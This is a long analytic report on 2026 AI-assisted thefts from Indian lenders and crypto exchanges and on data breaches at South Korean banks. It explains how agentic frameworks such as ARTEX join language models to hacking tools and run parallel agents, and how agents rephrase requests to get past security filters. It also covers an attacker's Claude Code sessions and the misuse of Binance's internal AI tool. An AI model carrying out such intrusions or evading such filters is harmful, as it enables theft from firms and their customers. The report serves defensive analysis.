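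CERT-In does not attribute the altered records to Crafty Falcon. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) links the abuse of trusted business workflows to AI-assisted attacks, and the same thieves may have adopted a second method. But criminals diverted payments by changing suppliers' bank details long before AI agents existed, so the method is weak evidence of who used it.

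## What AI tools did in the attacks

CERT-In concluded that the attackers relied on AI tools, and that the tools cut the time between entry and theft from days to a few hours. A skilled person could carry out every step of these thefts without AI. There is fairly strong evidence that the attackers used AI, but much less about how much of the work they left to it.

### How an agentic offensive framework works

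A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text. On its own it cannot connect to a lender's server or try a password. An agentic offensive framework joins the model to ordinary security software that can do these things, and runs the two in a loop:

1. The model reads the goal and the record of earlier attempts, then writes down the next action.
2. The framework passes that action to a suitable tool, such as a program that lists the services running on a server.
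3. The tool acts and returns a result, which may be only an error message.
4. The framework adds the result to the record, and the model reads it and chooses again.

The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or gives up, or the user stops it.

Older automated scanners also run hundreds of checks unattended, but they follow a list that someone wrote in advance. If a server returns an unexpected error, a scanner typically records it and moves on. A model can read the error, infer a likely cause and write a different request. The inference may well be wrong, but the model can easily try again.

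Frameworks often run several agents at once. One might examine a firm's website while a second studies its mobile app and a third reads code the firm's programmers have posted publicly. If the third agent finds a password, the framework can pass it to the first, which tries it on the website's login page. CERT-In found attackers dividing up work this way in the intrusions it described on 20 November, with some agents looking for targets and others working out what a compromised account had permission to do.

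The model depends on the results it receives, which can mislead it. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes tricking one such framework into attacking itself.

### ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn

That framework, ARTEX, is the best documented of the three tools that Poireault lists from the November advisory. Its developer writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 and released the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Its stated purpose is penetration testing, which means finding a system's weaknesses before criminals do. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that ARTEX works with a language model the user chooses and creates agents that specialise in different hacking tasks.

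Autumn-27 removed the code on 8 October 2026, the day before CERT-In's warning about payment APIs. In a statement that Cox quotes, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed source and that updates would stop.

By then other people had copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles (the web pages from which users control the tool) visible from the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. Someone posted an English translation on GitHub on the day the original disappeared, and by late November users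 had made more than 6,900 copies of it.

Those figures are a poor guide to the number of criminals. Researchers and authorised testers ran many of the consoles, and Intezer counted a console twice if it moved to a new internet address. The typical console stayed online for only eight days, so its user could have been a programmer trying out the tool or a thief. The timing also doesn't prove that the removal caused the growth, because news of the attacks was drawing attention to ARTEX during those weeks.

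Poireault describes CyberStrikeAI as a penetration testing framework and Cairn as an "attack search engine", presumably one that searches for a sequence of steps that will get an attacker in. According to Cox, Google's threat intelligence team classes both, along with ARTEX, as frameworks that run multiple agents. Poireault calls Crafty Falcon's tools Chinese-made but does not name the developers of CyberStrikeAI or Cairn.

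ARTEX builds on the PentAGI framework, so an investigator could plausibly mistake traces of ARTEX for traces of PentAGI. The number of different tools the attackers used is therefore uncertain.

### What CERT-In credits to AI

CERT-In describes attackers using AI tools at most stages of an intrusion. In the wider attacks it reported on 20 November, CERT-In found that the frameworks searched for exposed systems and attacked login credentials. According to Poireault, the tools let those attacking the financial firms write and refine many tailored scripts and adapt their payloads (the malicious code or data they send) to the target's responses.

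AI may have been most useful for tailoring the attacks to each victim. Every lender's payment software is a little different, so the attackers had to understand each victim's code before they could send its system a convincing request. A programmer might need several days to work out which messages make an unfamiliar payment system release a loan, while a language model can read the code in minutes and suggest which parts to try first.

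AI tools also save time by adapting to responses. According to The Hacker News, attackers changed their scripts, requests and methods after errors or blocked attempts, or after learning something from the target. For example, a firm's security filter might block a request because it contains a suspicious word. A fixed script would fail every time, but an agent could rephrase the request and retry perhaps 20 times before anyone looked at the first alert.

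Poireault quotes CERT-In's strongest claim, that the tools let attackers "execute complete attack chains autonomously at machine speed". IANS reports a weaker version, in which the tools can carry out large parts of an attack with very little human help. These descriptions of what the tools can do don't establish that software ran any of the Indian thefts from beginning to end.

People almost certainly did some of the work. An AI agent could have sent the false payment instructions, but the thieves also needed mule accounts to receive the money, and somebody had to recruit the account holders or buy their logins. A person probably also chose to attack on holidays and weekends.

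### Traces of the tools

CERT-In and its financial team observed attackers using the named tools, sometimes in combination, against the affected firms. This is the most direct evidence that the attacks involved AI. The tools are built around language models, so if the two teams identified them correctly, the attackers used more than ordinary automation.

Identifying the AI tools used in an attack is difficult. According to The Hacker News, ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. An investigator who has only the victim's logs must infer the tool from its behaviour. One sign is a series of login attempts exactly one second apart, but a simple script with no AI could produce the same pattern.

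The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 altered versions, according to The Hacker News. It found agents that changed how they identified themselves to servers with each burst of login attempts and replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. A lender that blocked one address might see the attempts resume from another, and might mistake them for the work of an unrelated visitor.

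Investigators would have much better evidence if they had examined the attackers' server or found an unprotected console, where they could read the agents' instructions and results. Poireault does not report whether CERT-In had such evidence. But CERT-In had access to several victims, did its own forensic work, and named particular products instead of warning about "AI" in general. These are good reasons to believe that at least some of the attackers ran these tools.

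CERT-In's warning is stronger evidence that attackers used AI tools than that the tools did most of the work. An attacker could use ARTEX for two days to find a forgotten test server, then log in and send every payment by hand. Investigators would correctly report that the attacker had used ARTEX, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the tool had made the payments too.

### Scripts that differ only slightly

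CERT-In also found that the attackers wrote large numbers of custom scripts during the attacks. Many of these did the same job, with each version quickly refining the one before. According to Poireault, the agency considered this pattern "consistent with AI-generated code", though similar scripts can also be produced in other ways.

Criminals have long used programs that make altered copies of malware so that antivirus products will not recognise them. Human programmers also produce many versions of a script while getting it to work.

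The differences between versions can help show which explanation is right. Suppose a script asks a lender's server for a list of loans, and the server rejects the request because the date is in the wrong format. A program that makes disguised copies might rename everything in the script but would repeat the mistake. A person would correct the date, probably after a few minutes, and leave the rest alone. A language model might correct the date and rewrite the whole script, with new names and comments, in under a minute. Sixty scripts made in an hour, each with the previous one's error corrected, would be very hard to explain without AI.

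CERT-In's description fits this case better than it fits a disguising program, because the attackers were refining their scripts. A team of fast human programmers is harder to rule out, because Poireault does not report how many scripts there were or how many minutes separated them.

The scripts are also poor evidence that an agent acted alone. A thief could have pasted each error message into a chatbot and copied the corrected code back, as many programmers do, and the result would look much the same to an investigator. CERT-In's phrase "AI-assisted development" covers both possibilities. Its 20 November advisory refers to "multiple agents or automated workers", which could also include conventional programs.

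### From days to a few hours

On 15 October, before it had named Crafty Falcon, CERT-In published its estimate of the time saved. The estimate starts when the attacker gets in, so it leaves out the search for a way in. The same advisory reported that groups of agents ran in parallel for "hours to days" to achieve the attackers' goals. The two findings are compatible, because agents could spend two days looking for a way in and then need only three hours from entry to theft. Those three hours matter most to the victim, because they are the only time it has an intruder in its systems to detect.

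Much of the time saved can come from running AI agents in parallel. Suppose an intruder finds 24 things to check, such as stored passwords and connections to other servers, and each takes half an hour. One person would need 12 hours, probably over two days, while eight agents would need an hour and a half.

Eight people could also do this work in an hour and a half, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI. A criminal team that large is realistic when a single theft can bring in several crore rupees, but it is expensive and awkward to run. Eight skilled intruders would each want a share, and they would all have to work at 2 a.m. on a holiday and keep telling one another what they had found.

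Ordinary automation explains less of the attacks, because nobody can write a script to trigger payments until they have worked out how the lender's software behaves, which is the slow part of attacking an unfamiliar firm. Once the thieves knew how to make the software pay out, a simple script could send 300 payments without a language model.

The attackers' growing familiarity with their victims is a more serious rival explanation for their speed. When the thieves returned to firms that had not fully repaired their systems, they would already have known the layout and had working scripts, and perhaps an unchanged password, so they would have been faster even without AI. If CERT-In's figure of a few hours comes partly from repeat attacks, it exaggerates what the tools contributed. It is also unclear whether the "days" refer to earlier attacks in the same campaign or to break-ins generally.

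Cox reports that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), in a November warning about ARTEX, judged that the tool could complete an entire hack in a few hours. This makes CERT-In's figure believable, although the FBI was describing the tool's general abilities, not timing the Indian thefts.

It is very likely that the attackers used AI, and fairly likely that they used agents for at least part of the work. Without AI, the speed would require a large team, the scripts would require fast programmers, and CERT-In would have to be mistaken about the traces of the tools. AI use is a simpler explanation for all three together.

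### Conventional weaknesses

CERT-In found that the weaknesses were conventional, which is evidence against the claim that AI made these attacks possible. A human intruder ten years ago could have made just as much use of a password shared between a test server and a live one.

Thieves stole through payment systems long before AI agents existed. In February 2016, thieves who also struck over a weekend sent false transfer instructions in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and stole about $81 million.

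But a conventional weakness can still take skill to exploit. A thief who finds a working password for a lender's test server must then understand the lender's code, imitate its app and get requests past its list of approved addresses. Some people could do this only with an agent's help, so AI would have made the theft possible for them, even though an expert could have managed without it. Nobody outside the campaign knows whether Crafty Falcon needed that help, because CERT-In's label does not identify anyone whose skills could be judged.

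AI also changes which firms are worth attacking. Suppose an expert needs three days to examine a lender and finds a way to steal from one lender in 30. Each theft then takes him an average of 90 days, so he will probably concentrate on the largest targets. If agents examine the lenders and he spends an hour reviewing each result, a theft takes him 30 hours, and small lenders become worth his time. He could have carried out any one of those thefts without AI, but there would have been far fewer of them.

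Speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If a lender's staff check weekend alerts on Monday morning, an intruder who gets in on Friday night and needs four days will still be at work when they arrive, and they may stop him before any money moves. With the same weakness and the same alert, an intruder who needs only four hours will have taken the money by Saturday morning. By speeding up attacks, AI probably increased the number of successful thefts, even if the attackers used no technique that only an AI could have devised.

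The finding also doesn't show the limits of what AI can do, because an agent that finds a working password doesn't need to spend hours looking for an unknown flaw. Thefts from poorly protected firms are therefore weak evidence of how AI would fare against well-protected ones.

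## The theft of wallet keys from crypto exchanges

According to Poireault, CERT-In warned that Crafty Falcon targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and other virtual digital asset service providers, stole wallet keys, and drained money from wallets. "Virtual digital asset" is the Indian legal term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens, so the warning also covers firms such as custodians, which store coins for others. As reported, CERT-In named no exchange that had lost money and gave no figure for the losses, which could range from a small theft at one exchange to much larger thefts at several.

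A stolen wallet key is harder to deal with than a stolen access token. A lender can cancel a token, and the thief then has to break in again. A wallet key works from any computer, without further contact with the exchange, so an exchange could change every password and rebuild every server and still lose its coins. The exchange has to move the coins to a wallet with a new key before the thief moves them.

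### How a key moves coins

A crypto wallet stores keys rather than coins. The blockchain records how much each address holds, and the key for an address authorises payments from it.

An exchange usually gives each customer a deposit address and holds the key to it. Suppose Asha sends 0.1 bitcoin to her deposit address. The exchange credits her in its internal ledger, and its software later moves the coins into a common wallet. If she then sells the bitcoin to Ravi, another customer, the exchange updates its ledger and records nothing on the blockchain. It needs a key only when coins move between wallets or leave the exchange.

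The key is a very large random number, *k*. Software multiplies it by *G*, a fixed point on a mathematical curve, to get a public key, *P* = *kG*. This takes a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical way to work back from *P* to *k*. Bitcoin supports two methods of signing. In the simpler one, the Schnorr scheme, the software takes these steps:

1. It writes the transfer as a message that includes the destination and the amount.
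2. It picks a new random number, *r*, and computes *R* = *rG*.
3. It computes *e*, a numerical fingerprint of *R*, *P* and the message.
4. It computes *s* = *r* + *ek*, and sends out *R* and *s* as the signature.

The network's computers then check that *sG* = *R* + *eP*, without receiving *k*. For example, if *k* is 7, *r* is 5 and *e* is 3, then *s* is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, and 26*G* equals 5*G* + 3 × 7*G*. Real keys have up to 78 digits, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. If someone changes the amount or the destination, *e* changes and the check fails.

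A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not who, or whether a customer requested the withdrawal. Payment APIs have a similar weakness.

### Why a signed transfer is hard to reverse

Once the signature passes, the network adds the transfer to a block of transactions, and later blocks build on that one. Bitcoin adds a new block about every ten minutes. To remove an old transfer, someone would have to rebuild its block and all the later ones faster than everyone else adds new ones, which would take an enormous amount of computing power. The network has no central operator that could correct the record.

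The rupees stolen from lenders went first into mule accounts, where a bank can freeze any money the thieves have not yet transferred, withdrawn as cash or exchanged for cryptocurrency. No bank controls a thief's crypto wallet, so the thief can empty it without anyone's permission.

Some tokens, however, have an issuer that can block them. Tether, for example, issues a token meant to stay worth one US dollar, and it can freeze the tokens at a particular address. An exchange can also freeze stolen coins if a thief deposits them there. Thieves therefore tend to quickly swap tokens that an issuer can freeze for coins such as bitcoin, which have no issuer.

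Reversing the record itself is much rarer. In 2016 most users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum agreed to undo a theft of more than $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Others refused, and the currency split into two. An ordinary exchange can't expect a currency's users to undo a theft for it.

### Cold storage, several signatures and split keys

Cold storage protects a key from an intruder on the exchange's servers, but not from a dishonest employee with access to the safe or from a fire that destroys the only copy.

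Exchanges can reduce both dangers by requiring several approvals to move coins. For example, an exchange with ₹95 crore in a cold wallet could create three keys and give one each to its head of finance, its head of security and an outside custodian. If it uses a two-of-three multi-signature wallet, the blockchain enforces a rule that every transfer needs signatures from any two of the keys. A thief who steals only one key can't move the coins, and if one key is lost, the other two holders still can.

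Splitting a single key into shares gives similar protection. For example, the toy key 7 can be split into three shares using a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 4 at each step. The shares are the line's heights after one, two and three steps: 11, 15 and 19. Anyone with two shares can redraw the line and trace it back to 7. One share doesn't reveal the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through it. In more advanced systems, each holder's device computes part of a signature, and the whole key never exists in one place.

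| Arrangement | Thief copies one key or share | Exchange loses one key or share | Thief controls the system that prepares transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, online | Thief can take everything | Coins stuck without a backup | Thief can get transfers signed immediately |
| One key, offline | Thief can take everything | Coins stuck without a backup | Thief must trick one person into signing |
| Two-of-three multi-signature | Coins safe | Other two keys still work | Thief must trick two holders |
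| Two-of-three split key | Coins safe | Other two shares still work | Thief must trick two holders, or the software if it approves transfers automatically |

The last column shows the weak point. An approver normally sees a message like "Send 20 bitcoin to the hot wallet" on a screen, but her device signs the underlying data, which very few people can read. An intruder who controls the screen can trick two honest managers into approving a transfer to him without stealing their keys.

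Automatic approval can be less secure than approval by people. An exchange might split a hot wallet's key into two shares and keep them on separate servers, each of which approves any request from the exchange's withdrawal software. This protects the key if a thief breaks into one server, but a thief who controls the withdrawal software can get both approvals without deceiving anyone.

### Four documented thefts

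The CERT-In advisory gives no example of an exchange theft, but four well-documented cases show how such thefts can happen. Two are Indian and two took place in the week before the advisory.

| Exchange | Date | Estimated loss | Way in | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX | 18 July 2024 | About $235 million | Signers approved a disguised transaction | None |
| CoinDCX | 19 July 2025 | About $44 million | Probably an employee's laptop | None |
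| Binance | 29 October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Engineers' computers | Attackers used Binance's own AI tool |
| Mercado Bitcoin | Night of 1–2 November 2026 | $40 million to $49 million | Not explained in early statements | None |

### WazirX and CoinDCX

Attackers stole from a multi-signature wallet belonging to WazirX, then one of India's largest exchanges. A transfer needed three signatures from WazirX staff and a fourth from Liminal, which supplied the custody system. WazirX said Liminal's interface displayed one transaction while the signers approved another. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, so they could empty it without further signatures. Each company denied that its own systems were to blame.

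The stolen coins made up almost half of what WazirX held for customers, and the company could not replace them. It suspended withdrawals, went through a court-supervised restructuring in Singapore, and reopened in October 2025, 15 months later. The United States, Japan and South Korea jointly blamed North Korean hackers for the theft.

CoinDCX, another Indian exchange, lost much less. The theft was from an account holding the company's own money, which it used to supply funds for trading on a partner exchange. CoinDCX covered the loss from its reserves and offered up to a quarter of any recovered funds as a reward.

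According to CoinDCX's complaint to the police, the thief first moved a token worth about one dollar at 2.37 a.m. on a Saturday, and took the $44 million about seven hours later. The first transfer is very similar to the ₹1 payments that CERT-In described in 2026, but a small test is an obvious precaution for any thief, so the similarity is poor evidence of a connection. Police arrested a CoinDCX software engineer whose login the thief had used. They suspected that outsiders had used an offer of freelance work to get malicious software onto his company laptop.

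There is no public evidence that AI played a part in either theft. Both happened more than a year before CERT-In's first warning about the payment thefts.

### Binance

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, also traced its theft partly to an offer of work. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the company's account of how the attackers reached its wallets:

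- **June:** A developer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed afterwards and replaced the device and credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a fictitious company and met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
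- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five hot wallets in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The attackers may never have had a wallet key. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence of a key leak. The company believed that the attacker had reached a service container, a self-contained piece of running software, and submitted unauthorised withdrawals through it. If Binance was right about the keys, its own systems signed those withdrawals. The update was incomplete at best, though, because it mentioned only one engineer's laptop and the later account involves three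 engineers.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began. The Straits Times reports that the attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorisations. The attackers had probably given themselves permission to move coins, in which case suspending customer withdrawals would not have stopped them.

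Binance first said it had frozen about $3 billion of the money. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) gives about $2.85 billion as of 3 November, or 45% of the total. That left about $3.5 billion beyond the company's reach. The article notes that the estimate of affected assets could change with token prices and further checks.

Customers were still mostly protected because Binance could afford to replace most of the affected assets. Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that the company had replaced 98% of them from its own funds. The rest were little-traded currencies that were harder to buy. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials.

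The AI that played a part here was Binance's own tool. The reports don't explain what it normally did. A company might, for example, give its programmers an AI assistant that can read shared code and run commands on their machines. An intruder with one programmer's login could then use it to do the same on a colleague's machine. This would resemble Crafty Falcon's abuse of cloud management services, since in both cases the company had already given a trusted tool broad permissions. The attackers may also have had AI of their own, but the use of Binance's tool doesn't show that they did.

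### Mercado Bitcoin

Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest exchange, lost far less than Binance, but its customers waited longer to regain access to their coins. The company did not at first confirm how much it had lost. *Mercado Bitcoin Hack* (Stone, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $40 million from the monitoring firm Hypernative, while *Largest crypto exchange in Brazil confirms cyberattack as millions flow out* (Greig, 2026) reports more than $46 million. *Mercado Bitcoin* (Radar Digital, 2026) cites the highest estimate, $48.6 million across 11 blockchains, from the analysis company Bitquery.

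The company said it had quickly contained an attack on its hot wallets, and promised to absorb the loss. Outside researchers disputed parts of this account. Radar Digital reports that the attackers emptied 36,042 deposit addresses on Ethereum and that transfers continued for four hours after the company announced it had contained the attack.

Greig also reports a dispute over whether the thieves had reached customers' funds. Mercado Bitcoin maintained that the attack had not harmed customers, while several security experts pointed to blockchain records of coins leaving customer wallets. Both could be partly right. If the thief empties Asha's deposit address but the exchange still owes her the same balance and pays it, she loses no money. Until then, though, she has to rely on the exchange's promise and can't use her coins.

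The attackers emptied 36,042 addresses, so they probably didn't steal the keys one at a time. Exchanges often generate all their deposit keys from one master secret so that they only have to back up that secret. A thief who copies it can work out every key. The attackers may have had such a secret, which would make this the closest of the four cases to the key thefts CERT-In described. But they could also have controlled the system that signs transactions for those addresses, as the Binance attackers seem to have done.

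Mercado Bitcoin published the addresses that received the stolen coins, which helped other companies watch for them. Tether froze about $4.5 million. By 4 November the exchange reported that about $15 million had been blocked in total, according to C-Level's *Mercado Bitcoin afirma ter bloqueado US$ 15 milhões em criptomoedas após ataque* (2026). That was roughly a third of the outside estimates. The company planned to restore customers' access to their accounts gradually from 9 November. On 12 November, iProUP's *Mercado Bitcoin reanudará depósitos y retiros la próxima semana tras el hackeo* (2026) reported that deposits and withdrawals in Brazilian currency would resume the following week, but affected customers still could not reach their crypto.

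None of these reports describes any use of AI in the theft. The attack came overnight before a Brazilian public holiday, which fits CERT-In's description of when Crafty Falcon attacks, but thieves in general prefer times when offices are empty.

### The attackers' own AI

The use of AI is clearer in the breach of Chainalysis, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency and was helping to follow the Mercado Bitcoin coins. Greig reports that Chainalysis announced the breach in the same week as the Binance theft. Hackers had used AI-backed tools to get into its systems and took users' names, email addresses and job roles. The breach is closer to CERT-In's account of Crafty Falcon than the Binance theft is, at least in its use of AI, but the hackers took data, and Greig does not mention any stolen coins.

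Binance could have limited what its internal AI tool was allowed to do on engineers' machines, but Chainalysis could not control which tools its attackers used and could only make its systems harder to enter.

No source connects any of the four exchange thefts to Crafty Falcon. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, which North Korea denied, and Mercado Bitcoin had not named an attacker by 3 November. CERT-In's warning came days after the Binance and Mercado Bitcoin thefts and added exchanges to the list of targets, but CERT-In was responding to reports from firms that had suffered repeated attacks. The Binance attackers also got in by deceiving engineers over several months rather than through a forgotten test server.

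## The South Korean bank breaches and the question of who is behind Crafty Falcon

In the best-documented attack with one of Crafty Falcon's tools, someone used ARTEX to steal customer data from South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. The main account is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October, two days before CERT-In's warning about payment APIs. The attacker had left detailed records online, so investigators could see much more of the campaign than they normally could from a victim's logs.

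### The banks and the stolen data

Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, counted at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that breaches at seven or more institutions exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The count of nine may include banks that the attacker failed to breach.

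Two banks account for nearly all the affected customers. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana, two other large banks. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

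None of these reports describes stolen money. But a scammer who knows a customer's income and loan limit can make a very convincing offer by phone. On 6 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the hacked companies about phishing and loan scams.

The attacker entered one bank through a service that lets brokers check the progress of loan applications, and another through a system that employees use for work on their phones. Banks may guard secondary systems like these, and like the Indian lenders' test servers, less carefully than their main ones. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the authorities told financial companies to inspect every system reachable from outside for missing or weak login checks. The attacker in Korea therefore probably relied on conventional weaknesses too.

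### The folders the attacker left open

CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address, according to Coker. The server there ran ARTEX and had an open directory, a folder whose contents anyone can view in a web browser. The directory contained instructions in Chinese for an AI on how to carry out penetration tests.

The instructions included the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main one. It also had open folders, which held ARTEX's settings and the attacker's Claude Code session histories. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets an AI model write and run programs on the user's computer.

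ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also ran sessions in Claude Code, some of them using GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so these sessions did not always involve Claude. Bot Mutiny notes that the report it relays does not identify the model used in the remaining sessions, so it is unclear how much of the work Anthropic's models did.

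CrowdStrike also thought the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which buys access to a model and sells it on. The company that makes the model may then see only the reseller's account, which would make it harder to notice one criminal among the reseller's customers or to tell investigators who that customer was.

### How the person and the AI divided the work

ARTEX did much of the technical work. According to Coker, the attacker used it mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. A person supplied the instructions and decided what to do with the data. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, said that using AI agents let one person attack many organisations in a very short time.

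Press accounts of the logs do not report how many times the person stepped in, so they cannot be used to calculate the percentage of the work done by AI. But they describe the attacker going back to Claude Code for several separate jobs, so the person probably did more than press a button.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. This may be true in general, but the Korean case is weak evidence for it, because the attacker asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher. That request suggests the attacker had some training in the field, or at least wanted to appear to have it.

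Reports differ on whether the attacker wanted money. According to Bot Mutiny, BleepingComputer reported that the attacker had "no specific plan" to make money from the data. CrowdStrike, quoted in Claims Journal, assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker is "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated". The logs support CrowdStrike's assessment, because the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it. Both accounts can be right if the attacker stole the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards.

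### A résumé with two ages

The reports that the attacker is a 26-year-old in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong also come from the résumé, which gave that age and location and listed an education at South China University of Technology. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker.

It could not confirm this, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). The user had first entered a September 2007 birth date, which would make the person 19. A job applicant might lie about their age, and a criminal might invent the whole identity. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

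The attacker's carelessness is a reason to take the résumé seriously, because someone who leaves session histories in open folders is unlikely to have laid an elaborate false trail. Still, nobody had named or charged a suspect when Stanciuc wrote on 8 October.

The police had not determined whether they were looking for one person or an organised group. According to Lee, they had found 28 IP addresses connected with the attacks, and said that most of them served to hide the attacker's real traces. They cautioned that an IP address cannot establish where an attacker is. The Hong Kong server does not establish this either, since anyone can rent a server there from abroad.

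### Vapor Panda, an espionage group with the same tool

Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a very different attacker was using ARTEX. The group, which CrowdStrike links to China and has followed since 2021, mainly collects intelligence.

From 17 October, Vapor Panda used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported that the group had compromised about 140 of them in 11 days. That figure includes both confirmed break-ins and cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group was active inside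 the systems of nine organisations.

Meyers told Kapko that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is at least 37 times as many, though an agent may waste many of them on attempts a person would skip. This difference makes CERT-In's phrase "machine speed" more believable for the Indian attacks.

A person still directed the agents. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which ARTEX had labelled some messages as human instructions, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). They were in Chinese, with times in China's time zone. In one intrusion, the operator gave an agent old authentication keys that the victim had probably never replaced, and the agent used them to read people's email.

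One other case suggests that ARTEX can do more by itself. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which looks for security flaws and warns the owners, said an AI agent acting autonomously attacked its network in September. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the agent went from first entry to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The institute's account covers the break-in, and a person may well have chosen the target.

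Microsoft had already linked ARTEX to another group, which it calls Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike considers that activity separate from Vapor Panda's. By the end of October, ARTEX therefore had at least three apparently separate users: a data thief, Vapor Panda and Storm-0940.

### The case for blaming Chinese hackers

Some Indian newspapers blamed China before CERT-In had named Crafty Falcon. A Mathrubhumi headline on 29 October attributed the attacks on small lenders to Chinese hackers. A week later, the headline of CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) made the narrower claim that the tools were linked to China, and CERT-In's findings support only that claim.

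The trade press also pointed out that investigators had mostly linked earlier attacks with these tools to China. If most known users of a tool are Chinese speakers, the next user is more likely to be one too, but how much more likely depends on who else had the tool at the time.

Suppose an investigator starts with a one in five chance that the thieves speak Chinese, then learns that they used ARTEX. If Chinese speakers were ten times as likely as other thieves to use it, the chance rises to about 71%. If they were only twice as likely, it rises to 33%. These numbers are invented, but the first case is closer to the situation in September, when ARTEX was a little-known project by a developer who wrote in Chinese. The second is closer to the situation in November, after people had copied it thousands of times and Bot Mutiny had reported versions in English and Korean.

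Some of the Indian thefts took place before 9 October, when CERT-In first warned about them. If the thieves were already using ARTEX then, that is moderately good evidence that they spoke Chinese. The use of ARTEX in the late October and November thefts is much weaker evidence of this.

CrowdStrike judged the Korean attacker to be a Chinese speaker partly because ARTEX came from China, so citing the Korean case as evidence that ARTEX users are Chinese is partly circular. The Chinese prompts are separate evidence, but no comparable prompts from the Indian attacks have become public.

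Even if the attacker speaks Chinese, they may not live in China or work for its government. The Chinese foreign ministry told Reuters that it was not familiar with the Korean case and that China opposes hacking, but such denials are routine and are weak evidence either way. The motive is more informative. CrowdStrike's *Now Live* describes Chinese groups as the main intelligence-collection threat to financial firms, especially in South and Southeast Asia, but Crafty Falcon drained accounts and wallets, which fits ordinary criminals better than spies.

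North Korea is another possibility, particularly for the thefts from crypto exchanges. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* describes a North Korean group called Golden Chollima that targets places with many cryptocurrency and fintech firms, including India. The group usually makes smaller thefts at a steady pace. It resembles Crafty Falcon only in general ways, and CrowdStrike's description does not connect the two.

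The hackers very likely had help from people in India who supplied the mule accounts. The hackers could have hired these people from abroad, so an arrested mule might know nothing about who broke in.

### Evidence that would connect the thefts

Traces of ARTEX at two victims could come from one attacker or from two unrelated attackers who downloaded the same program. To link both attacks to one attacker, investigators would need to find something that unrelated attackers are unlikely to have in common.

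| Evidence | Would suggest one attacker | Could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | One rented server controls both intrusions in the same week | Many attackers may use the same relay service |
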